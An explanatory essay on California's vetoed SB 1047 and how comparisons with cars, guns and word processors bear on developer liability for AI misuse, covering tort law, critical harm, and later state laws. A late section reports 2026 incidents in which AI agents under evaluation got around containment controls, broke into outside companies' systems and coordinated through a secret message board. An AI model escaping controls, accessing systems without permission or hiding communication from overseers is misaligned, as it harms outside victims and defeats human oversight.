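# Cars, Word Processors, Guns and Chemicals: Comparisons Used in the SB 1047 Debate over Responsibility for Misuse of AI

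## What SB 1047 required, and the liability rules behind the comparisons

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February. The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required companies that train such models to take reasonable care to prevent a short list of catastrophes, including those that other people cause with the model.

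That inclusion caused much of the dispute. Opponents compared AI developers to makers of motors, word processors or guns, and argued that no such maker is responsible for what customers do with its products. Supporters replied that makers often are responsible. Judging these arguments requires knowing what the bill would have held developers responsible for, and what the law already holds ordinary manufacturers responsible for.

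Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) recount that Newsom endorsed the bill's safety aims in his veto message but concluded that California needed a different approach.

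### Developers and their duties

Few companies would have qualified as developers. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a developer as a person who carried out the initial training of a "covered model". Until 2027, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model (adjusting its numerical parameters with further data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the computing thresholds, and the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. A business that only bought access to someone else's model was not a developer. But a developer's duties extended to copies of its model, including some that other people had altered.

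Before releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to do three main things:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of "causing or materially enabling a critical harm";
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place against such harm;
- hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained that it would cause or materially enable such harm.

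The bill used "critical harm" to mean catastrophes such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The bill did not define "materially enable."

Before training started, the developer also needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut down models under its own control, and a written safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report a safety incident within 72 hours.

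A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have weighed the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive, so a developer could not have won just by showing that its rivals were equally lax, though that would have helped.

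### Breach of duty, and the fact of misuse

If a customer had got a covered model to give precise instructions for an attack on a power grid, and the attack had done $600 million of damage, the Attorney General would have had no case on those facts alone. The developer must also have committed a violation, such as skipping the assessment or installing safeguards that any competent tester would have found weak. A developer that had done this work properly would not have been liable under the duty of care, even if a clever criminal got around its safeguards.

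The ban on release fits that account less well, because it applied "if there is an unreasonable risk" and did not mention what the developer knew or could have discovered. Read literally, it might have applied to a developer that tested carefully but missed a danger. It is more likely that the ban was tied to the duty of care, because the bill listed factors for judging reasonable care and contained no express rule of liability without fault. But no court ever had to choose between these readings, and the wording would have given a developer's lawyer some grounds for concern.

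Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill for breaches of these duties. Civil penalties applied to violations from 2026 on that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing. For any later violation, it was 30 percent. For a model with $100 million of training compute, roughly the smallest that the bill covered, the maximum was therefore $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one.

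The maximum penalty therefore depended on the cost of the computing power used in training, not on the size of the injury. The Attorney General could separately seek monetary damages for the injury, punitive damages under the state's general rule for them, legal costs and an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). The bill did not cap damages. In the power-grid example, a careless developer that had used $100 million of compute faced a penalty of at most $10 million, plus a claim for damages that could be many times larger. The final text was vague about whose losses the Attorney General could claim.

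Accounts of the bill differ on when the state could act. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes a late amendment, requested by the AI company Anthropic, that let the Attorney General sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The bill's final wording was somewhat looser. The paragraph on civil penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the paragraphs on injunctions and damages did not. Even for the penalty, any death, injury or property damage caused by the violation would have counted, a much lower bar than "critical harm". Read literally, the text would have let the Attorney General ask a court, before anyone was hurt, to stop a developer from releasing an untested model.

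The bill also voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that shifted liability for a violation onto its customers. Its duties added to those under existing law and did not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies, so people injured through a model kept any claim they already had.

### The rules that already bind a maker

Those existing claims fall mostly under tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one person must pay for another's injury. The comparisons with cars and guns are essentially comparisons with tort law or with statutes that modify it.

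Negligence is its most common form. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), summarises the state's Civil Code as making people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care or skill. A grocer who knows that oil has spilled in an aisle and leaves it there for an hour is negligent towards a customer who slips on it. If the customer slips seconds after another shopper drops the bottle, the grocer probably hasn't been negligent, even though the injury is the same.

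How much care is enough? Judge Learned Hand put the question into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with no attendant aboard. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Say a non-slip mat costs the grocer $200 a year, and without it there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fall costing $50,000. Then P × L is $500, more than $200, and the grocer should buy the mat. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, P × L is only $50 and a reasonable grocer may do without. (Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, since few precautions remove a danger altogether.) Courts rarely do the sum in figures, and juries hear about reasonable people more often than about algebra, but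 it shows what the argument is about.

The same calculation can be applied to a covered model, using invented costs and probabilities. Suppose a set of tests and filters costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by 1 in 100. The expected saving is $5 million, so the developer should take the precaution. If the tests and filters lower the chance by only 1 in 1,000, the expected saving drops to $500,000, and on this test the developer may reasonably decline. A developer can estimate the cost of the tests, and the bill set a minimum for the damage, but nobody had a good estimate of the probability. Kohler and Klaus similarly observe that the two camps in the debate largely shared the goals of safety and innovation, but differed over how likely and how close the harms were.

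The calculation also shows why damages mattered more than the penalty. A developer that expects to lose only $10 million if the attack happens saves an average of $100,000 by lowering the chance of the attack by one percentage point, so it will not spend $2 million to do so. It has a financial reason to buy the safeguards only if it expects to pay for a good part of the loss.

Under strict liability, a person can be liable no matter how careful they were. In California, a dog's owner is liable for its bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner had no reason to expect it to. Courts apply a version of this rule to products, but the injured person must prove a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. An electric kettle that leaves the factory with a loose handle has a manufacturing defect. If the design specifies a handle too weak for a full kettle, every kettle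 made to it has a design defect. If the lid releases steam in a way users would not expect and the leaflet doesn't mention it, the warning is defective. Deliberate misuse, such as throwing boiling water at someone, does not make a sound kettle defective.

SB 1047 did not impose a general rule of strict liability on developers. Its main test was reasonable care, so comparing a developer to a manufacturer who is strictly liable for a defective part likens the developer to someone the law treats more severely in that respect. Courts have also disagreed over whether software is a "product" at all, which further complicates the comparison.

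Foreseeability limits responsibility to the general kinds of harm that a reasonable person could expect. A homeowner who leaves a swimming pool unfenced next to a playground can foresee that a child will wander in, without knowing which child or on what day. This standard is easy to meet for many products, since anyone who sells a million of anything can foresee that a few buyers will misuse it. Foreseeability alone therefore doesn't make the seller liable. Under the Hand formula, there must also have been a precaution worth taking.

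A superseding cause breaks the link between a careless act and an injury. Suppose a roofer carelessly leaves a ladder against a house overnight. If a stranger carries it three streets away and beats a man with it, the assault supersedes the roofer's carelessness and the roofer owes the victim nothing. But the roofer may well be liable if a burglar climbs the ladder into an upstairs bedroom, because burglary is one of the reasons for not leaving ladders against houses. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a third person's act, even a crime, does not relieve the careless party of liability if the likelihood of that act is part of what makes the conduct negligent.

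Under tort law, a maker can be liable for a customer's crime, but not merely because the crime was predictable. Liability depends on whether the maker had a duty to guard against that kind of crime, and courts have ruled differently on that duty for different products. SB 1047 would have settled the question by statute for covered models and the harms it listed.

### Whether the bill created new liability

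Supporters often presented the bill as a restatement of developers' existing duties. Kohler and Klaus write that tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others, and that the bill mostly clarified the steps for meeting that standard. The Brookings commentary makes the same argument.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed this in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August. Its lawyers argued that existing liability for software is narrow. A contract between developer and user usually governs the software's use, they said, and courts then bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. They added that the bill required audits, protocols and testing that tort law does not, and that penalties tied to computing costs and orders to shut down or delete a model go well beyond ordinary tort remedies.

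The letter was right about remedies, and Kohler and Klaus concede as much when they write that the bill would have broadened the state's authority. The argument from contract is weaker, because the victims of a chemical attack have no contract with the AI developer and death is not a purely economic loss. (A cyberattack that cost businesses $500 million in lost trade and injured nobody would be a harder case.) Neither side could show how a court would treat a negligence claim against an AI developer over a stranger's attack. Even if developers have a general duty of reasonable care, a court might not hold that it covers a criminal's use of a model. For such attacks, the bill would have done more than clarify the law, because it would have replaced a disputed inference from old cases with an explicit duty.

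### Three drafts

The bill changed a great deal between February and August, and three versions matter most. Speakers who compared it to a law on motors or word processors were not all talking about the same version.

- The March draft, which the Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 2 April, turned on "hazardous capability": a model's capacity to enable one of the listed catastrophes in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had such a capability or came close to it. It certified the determination under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the determination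 could still train and release the model, but only with safeguards and only if no unreasonable risk remained.
- The June draft appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. "Critical harm" had taken the place of hazardous capability. The developer's protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" such harm. The committee's amendments also removed the "limited duty exemption", the successor to the positive safety determination.
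- The final text of late August replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care and "enabling" with "materially enabling". It dropped the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division.

The final text let a developer comply by taking reasonable precautions, even if misuse remained possible, so it mostly avoids the objection that no manufacturer can vouch in advance for everything people may do with its product. The objection has some force against the March draft, under which a developer had to reason, before a model existed, about what it could do in expert hands. But even that draft required the developer only to "reasonably exclude" a capability, not to guarantee its absence, and failure to meet this standard brought further duties rather than a ban. Brookings judges that reasonable assurance was probably the more demanding standard and that reasonable care was better established,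 with centuries of precedent.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter shows how quickly criticism of the bill could go out of date. The firm spent much of the letter criticizing the perjury provision, which was gone by the end of the month. It also complained that the bill covered fine-tuned models regardless of cost. Brookings lists that complaint among the misrepresentations of the bill, a little unfairly, because the June draft had a computing threshold for fine-tuned models but no minimum cost. The $10 million minimum was added later. A comparison from the spring or early summer of 2024 may therefore be a fair criticism of the draft its speaker had read but a poor one of the bill that reached the governor.

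### What later laws did about responsibility for harm

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). It has been in force since January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill written shortly before it passed, calls it much narrower than SB 1047. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. The act does not prescribe how safe a model must be, and it does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have.

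SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, and the Attorney General enforces them. SB 1047 would have allowed a $100 million penalty for a first violation involving a model with $1 billion of training compute. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue a company that has violated their rights, but this right does not extend to people injured with the help of a model.

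New York's RAISE Act (for Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original text set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, as Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) records, and up to $30 million for later ones, but the legislature has since replaced it. Under the current version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations are failures to publish required documents or report incidents, false statements, and a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework. The section creates no private right of action. It still lets a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, so it does not settle the dispute over third-party misuse. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*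 (2026) reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law carries the same penalties as New York's, and that it too is enforced by the Attorney General and creates no private right of action. The Illinois law adds a required annual audit by an independent third party from 2028. Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027* notes that people injured by an AI system must still rely on existing law such as negligence and product liability.

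All three laws penalise a developer for concealing risks or, in some form, for departing from its published commitments. None enacts SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care against a stranger's catastrophic use of a model. Courts applying tort law still decide whether a developer is liable for such use, though some would take that decision away from them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from tort liability for their customers' misuse if they opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight.

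## What counted as critical harm

Developers' duties under SB 1047 concerned only "critical harm", so the definition of that term set the outer limit of their responsibility for other people's crimes. Section 22602(g) of the final text listed four categories of harm, (A) to (D), and three exclusions. A harm counted only if it fell into one of the four categories and a covered model or covered model derivative had caused or "materially enabled" it.

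### The four limbs

Limb (A) covered mass casualties from the "creation" or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Financial loss was irrelevant. If someone scattered radioactive material in a city centre and the clean-up cost $2 billion but nobody fell ill, limb (A) would not have applied. It also would not have applied to a nerve agent that police found in a garage before anyone had used it, although the Attorney General might have called that an imminent threat to public safety. An accident that poisoned a whole neighbourhood while someone was still making the weapon would have counted, because "creation" was enough.

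Limb (B) covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure meant physical or virtual systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. A regional power grid would qualify. The model also had to contribute by "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack.

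Those words about the model's role were added late. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2024 referred to at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The June draft added mass casualties but still did not specify the model's contribution beyond "causing or enabling" the harm. Under the final wording, an attack on a power grid would not have fallen within limb (B) merely because a model had explained in general terms how a grid balances supply and demand.

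Limb (C) covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model's own conduct. The model had to act with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision. Its conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss, and had to be conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Only crimes in California's Penal Code that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted, along with soliciting or aiding and abetting them. Theft and arson therefore counted, but manufacturing methamphetamine did not, because that offence is in the Health and Safety Code.

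The crimes that counted changed with each draft. The April draft included any conduct that would be criminal if a human did it. The June draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed with its analysis, required a serious or violent felony. The final text fell between the two, covering ordinary theft but excluding offences that require no guilty state of mind.

Limb (D) was a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" comparable in severity to those in the other limbs. It had no dollar figure and no examples. It might have covered the $2 billion radioactive clean-up, or a bombing with ordinary explosives that killed hundreds of people.

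The $500 million threshold applied only to limbs (B) and (C), as an alternative to mass casualties, and would have risen with inflation from 2026. The bill did not define "damage". Much of the cost of a long blackout comes from lost trade and spoiled food rather than broken equipment, so whether an attack on a grid reached the threshold could depend on whether "damage" included those losses.

### "Mass casualties" and "materially enable"

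The bill did not define "mass casualties". It gave no number and did not say whether the injured counted as well as the dead. Emergency planners use "mass-casualty incident" for an event that overwhelms local services, and in a rural county a dozen injured people may be enough to do that. A court might have adopted that meaning, or it might have required far more casualties because the bill used the phrase alongside nuclear weapons and $500 million of damage.

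SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, did set a number. It covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, from a single incident. *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) reproduces the act's wording, which also requires "expert-level assistance", whereas SB 1047's clause on weapons required only that the harm be "materially enabled".

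*Guide to SB 1047*, a sympathetic close reading of the August text by the blogger thezvi, interprets "materially enabled" as requiring a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome. According to the guide, legislators added "materially" to make clear that a small contribution was not enough, and courts would probably have read "enabled" alone the same way. This reading is sensible, but it is one supporter's interpretation and would not have bound a judge. A model that saved a weapons team a week in a two-year project would hardly have qualified, while one that solved a problem the team had been stuck on for a year would have. For cases in between, a court would have had only the ordinary meaning of "materially" to guide it.

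The drafters also used "materially" inconsistently. The testing clause still required developers to check for an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, without that word. The omission probably made no difference, since the definition of critical harm itself contained "materially".

### The two exclusions about causation

One of the three exclusions removed harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The other two concerned causation.

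Under the exclusion for combined software, a harm did not count if someone had combined a covered model with other software, including another model, and the covered model "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to cause the harm. Suppose a criminal's attack program used a covered model only to write daily summaries of its progress. The program would do the same damage without the summaries, so the exclusion would apply, however large the damage. It would not apply if the program depended on the model to decide what to attack and how.

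The remaining exclusion covered harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or materially enabled. According to thezvi, the August amendments meant that the model's part in a harm was not enough, and the developer had to have caused or materially enabled it. Because the list included storage, a developer that kept a model on a poorly protected server could not argue that it had never released the model if thieves used a stolen copy in an attack.

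Read literally, this exclusion removed very little, because a developer that creates a model has, in a sense, enabled everything that anyone later does with it. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned paper from August 2024, read the exclusion more broadly, predicting that judges would often apply a "but-for" test. A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. Under that test, if the attacker could and would have done the same thing without the developer's activities, the bill would not cover the harm.

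The but-for test works well when an attacker already had everything he needed, but badly when he could have used either of two companies' models. On the strictest reading, neither company is then a but-for cause, and neither would be held responsible for the attack. Courts do not usually accept that excuse. A poisoner, for example, is guilty even if a second poisoner was ready to kill the same victim. The bill blocked the excuse for information, because the public-information exclusion disregarded what other covered models could supply. The exclusion about the developer's acts had no such wording, so a developer's lawyer would have tried the argument there.

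### Five cases

The comparison with word processors brings to mind misuse such as forging a letter. For example, a tenant uses a covered model to write a reference from an employer who does not exist, and a landlord believes it. The tenant made no weapon and attacked no infrastructure, and the model did not act on its own. A false reference is not a grave harm to public safety, so it falls outside limb (D) too. It is therefore not a critical harm, however much the model contributed.

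A $2 million fraud would not count either. Suppose a swindler uses the model to imitate a chief executive's writing, and a clerk in the company's finance department sends him the money. The loss is 0.4 percent of the $500 million threshold. Even if he took $600 million, limb (B) would not apply, because tricking a clerk is not a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and neither would limb (C), because the swindler directed the model throughout. That would leave only limb (D), and a large private loss is not obviously a harm to "public safety and security". If the model instead carried out the $600 million fraud by itself with hardly any human oversight, limb (C) could apply, because theft is a Penal Code crime that requires intent.

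The car-ramming is harder to classify. A man asks a chatbot about the route of a parade and later drives a van into the crowd. A van is not one of the weapons in limb (A), there is no cyberattack, and the man does the driving himself. That leaves limb (D), which requires harm comparable to the rest of the list. Injuring three people would be terrible but would not meet that standard. Killing 80 probably would, but the harm would still almost certainly fall outside the bill. The parade route is in the local newspaper, so either the public-information exclusion would apply or the chatbot's help would not be material.

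A power grid is critical infrastructure, and an attack on one that causes $600 million in damage exceeds the threshold. Such an attack is a critical harm if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions that the attackers could not reasonably have found elsewhere, although liability would still have required a breach of duty. If the model gave only background information, limb (B) does not apply, even if the damage is the same.

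In the last case, the attack on the grid is the same, but the gang has members in two countries and uses a frontier model only to translate their emails. The damage is still $600 million, so the severity thresholds don't exclude this case. It would not count as critical harm, however, because the model neither conducted the attack nor gave instructions for it. Even without that requirement, translation would probably not have been a material contribution, because the gang could have used a bilingual friend or an ordinary translation program. The June draft was less clear because it required only that a model had "enabled" the harm. Translating the emails does help the gang work together, so a critic who raised this example in June had a fair point.

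### Ordinary misuse and the uncertain edge

Opponents often described developers' responsibility as much wider. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Assembly committee, argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, not with a developer who could not foresee or block "any and all conceivable uses" of a model. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress complained that an earlier draft would make developers answer for harm by any user of any app built on their model. The Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, quoted by Brookings, warned that coders would have to "predict every possible use of their model".

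The definition of critical harm limited what a developer had to consider to a short list of disasters. It did not include forged references, fraud against one company, a threatening letter, a getaway or a single shooting, which are roughly what people picture when they imagine the misuse of a word processor, a car or a gun. The bill left existing law to deal with everything smaller than the listed disasters.

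Opponents can accept that the bill covered only disasters and still use a weaker form of the comparison, in which the criminal alone should answer for a disaster, just as he does for a forgery. The size of a harm does not settle who should have prevented it, but it does affect how much prevention is reasonable. In the Hand formula, the loss, L, is a thousand times greater for a $500 million attack than for a $500,000 burglary, so a precaution that would be absurd against the burglary may be reasonable against the attack, even if the attack is much less likely.

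Critics had a better argument about where the definition ended. SC Magazine reported that they still found the bill too vague after the August amendments. Limb (D) was most open to this criticism because it let the state argue for harms the legislature had not named. In a comment thread under *Guide to SB 1047* on the forum LessWrong, a sceptic imagined the governor demanding that the Attorney General shut down Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because posts on X threatened democracy. Another commenter replied that the bill was specific about catastrophes and that it would be a stretch to claim such posts did $500 million of damage, but the sceptic had less faith in California's courts.

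Victims reported about $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2023. If criminals had used one popular model in crimes accounting for 5 percent of those losses, the total would be $625 million, even if no victim lost more than a few thousand dollars. The worry is that the state could have added up these losses and treated the total as a harm of comparable severity.

Limb (D) probably did not cover every loss of $500 million. Courts usually read a catch-all at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and the earlier limbs required more than financial loss. Limb (B) required an attack on critical infrastructure, and limb (C) required a model to commit crimes with little supervision. Those conditions would have been pointless if losses of any kind had been enough for limb (D). The model would also have to have materially enabled the losses, not just been present.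 Members of Congress made the opposite complaint to the sceptic's in a letter to Newsom dated 15 August. According to SC Magazine, they objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical mass casualties and neglected misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes, which were already doing harm. The signatories evidently did not expect limb (D) to cover deepfakes.

A company must apply the definition before release, to events that have not happened, so "probably" is not much comfort. The vagueness matters little for weapons, because a model that gives real help with a nerve agent is dangerous whether "mass" means a dozen people or a hundred, and the developer would run the same tests. It matters more for limb (D), where developers could not tell what to test for. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because SB 53 has no catch-all. According to the analysis of that bill by the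 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its list covers expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks and a few named crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. SB 53 leaves out cyberattacks that a person carries out with a model's precise instructions, which SB 1047 included.

### Harm without a customer

The harms discussed so far, like the comparisons with cars, guns and word processors, involve a person who uses a product to do wrong. The comparisons all depend on the idea that the customer, not the maker, chose to do so. But limb (C) covered criminal conduct by a model acting with little human supervision, even if the user had asked for something innocent or there was no user at all.

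If a driver steers a car into a crowd, the manufacturer can blame the driver. If an empty car sets off by itself, there is no driver to blame, and the obvious question is what was wrong with the car. A dog that gets out of its yard is a closer comparison for limb (C) than a tool in the wrong hands, although a careful developer would have had a defence, unlike the owner of a dog that bites.

The version of SB 1047 before the Assembly committee in June 2024 counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The committee noticed that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree by itself, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The test made sense for a person choosing between tools, but not for a machine acting on its own. The committee replaced it with an exclusion limited to information.

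Limb (C) can still involve a human wrongdoer. Someone might order an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools) to steal, and then leave it to work alone. The reference to aiding and abetting also covers a model that helps a human criminal without much oversight. The comparison with a misused tool partly applies in those cases, but not where the model goes beyond what anyone asked.

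In 2024 such cases were mostly hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July in a notice that it later updated (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that the models were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also entered other outside companies' environments, and that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

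Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched its own records, which covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs according to an earlier report by Fortune (2026). On 30 July the company published its findings. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that a Claude model had reached the internet during evaluations on three occasions and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

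In these incidents, the developers were testing their own models, and the victims were outsiders who had not agreed to take part. No customer misused the models, so the developers cannot defend themselves by saying they only made the tool.

However, unauthorized access alone is not a critical harm. Limb (C) also required death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss, on a scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The incidents illustrate the kind of conduct limb (C) described but not the severity it required.

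They also raise a question about limb (C)'s reference to crimes of intent. According to Fortune (2026) on 29 July, OpenAI had said that its models were not malicious and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Limb (C) would probably still have covered such conduct. California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and a person who did so to win a contest would be guilty even if they wished no one harm. The harder question is whether a model can "know" that it lacks permission. The June draft avoided this question by putting a human "with the requisite mental state" in the model's place. Dropping those words from the final text would have left room for argument.

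Even after a far worse accident of this kind, the bill's pre-release duties and its ban on release might not have applied, because they exempted developers who used a model exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". The state could have argued that an evaluation with reduced safeguards and leaky controls was not reasonable. More simply, it could have relied on the duties that began before training, which included cybersecurity protections and reasonable care to keep the model from posing unreasonable risks.

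SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in certain ways, including autonomous behaviour by a covered model that no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. The duty applied even if the model had not been released and no catastrophe had occurred. If the bill had been in force in July 2026 and had covered the models involved, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to decide within three days of learning about each break-in whether it met that description.

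## The exclusion for publicly accessible information

People who misuse a chatbot usually ask it for information, and much of its output derives from text that anyone may read. A developer sued under SB 1047 could therefore have argued that the attacker would have found the same information in a library. Under the California Legislature's final text, harm from information that a covered model output was not critical harm if the information was also "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court ever interpreted the clause.

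### The four conditions

The exclusion covered only information in a model's output. If a user asked a model how a power grid's control software works and then attacked the grid himself, the developer could invoke the exclusion. If the model broke into the grid on its own, the exclusion would not apply, even if every technique it used was in a textbook, because the harm would come from the model's actions.

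Computer code doesn't fit neatly into either category. Suppose a model writes a new attack program using well-known techniques. If "the information" means the program's exact text, nobody could have found it elsewhere, but the exclusion would then rarely apply, because models seldom reproduce a page word for word. If it means the underlying knowledge, the developer might escape responsibility for a working attack program because the techniques in it were already known. A court would probably have chosen a test between these two, such as whether the attacker could have found other material that served the same purpose.

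The information also had to be "reasonably" accessible to the public. A library book would qualify, and a journal article behind a $40 fee probably would too. A stolen file circulating in a closed forum probably would not, even though some members of the public could get it. The bill did not specify when the information had to be accessible. A model might output information in March that no public source contained, and a website might publish it in June, before an attack in September. The clause concerned harms, which suggests judging access around the time of the harm or of the output. If the time of the harm counted, the June publication might have protected a developer that had been careless in March. The bill also did not specify whether the state had to prove that the information was hard to get or the developer had to prove that it was easy to get.

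The most contested phrase is "an ordinary person". Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained its purpose in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He said that for the exclusion to apply, the information had to be accessible to people without highly specialized skills. For example, he wrote that it would be a critical harm if a model did an expert's work by synthesising obscure virology papers for someone who then released a biological weapon.

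The wording supports him less firmly than he suggests. A developer's lawyer would have argued that anyone with an internet connection can open an obscure paper, and that the clause referred only to getting information, not to understanding it. The state's lawyer would have answered that a layman who opens fifty papers he cannot follow has obtained very little information, and that the synthesis the attacker used was not available anywhere. The state's argument is stronger, because "ordinary person" adds almost nothing if access means only being able to download a file.

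The exclusion depended on what an ordinary person could access, even when the attacker was an expert. Suppose a model gave a trained chemist information that she could have found in specialist literature but a layman could not. The exclusion would not apply, and the developer would have had to argue instead that the model did not "materially enable" the harm, because she could have caused it without the model.

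A reader who commented on thezvi's guide to the bill thought the ordinary-person standard was too strict on developers, and proposed excluding anything that a human expert could obtain. The commenter reasoned that people already write computer viruses, so models should be allowed to write them too, and the law should focus on things that no expert can yet do. As an alternative, the commenter suggested limiting the change to cyber risks. That limit matters because an expert standard for weapons would have defeated most of the bill's purpose. The bill would not have covered a model that gave every customer the competence of a weapons scientist, since human experts already have that competence.

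### How the drafts changed the test

The first drafts had no separate exclusion for information. They relied on the "significantly more difficult" test, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out. The test compared the world with the model to the world without it, and counted everything the model contributed, including saved labour and clear explanation.

In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the exclusion's reference to an ordinary person with a test of whether the information was "otherwise publicly accessible". The committee made the change because, according to its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Wiener and the sponsors had meant the exclusion to cover only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online.

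Suppose a model organizes material that is all in public libraries so well that an amateur causes a harm he would otherwise have failed to cause. The harm counts under the March test, because it would have been much harder to cause without the model, but arguably not under the June test, because the material was public. The final text's reference to an ordinary person moved the bill partway back towards the March result.

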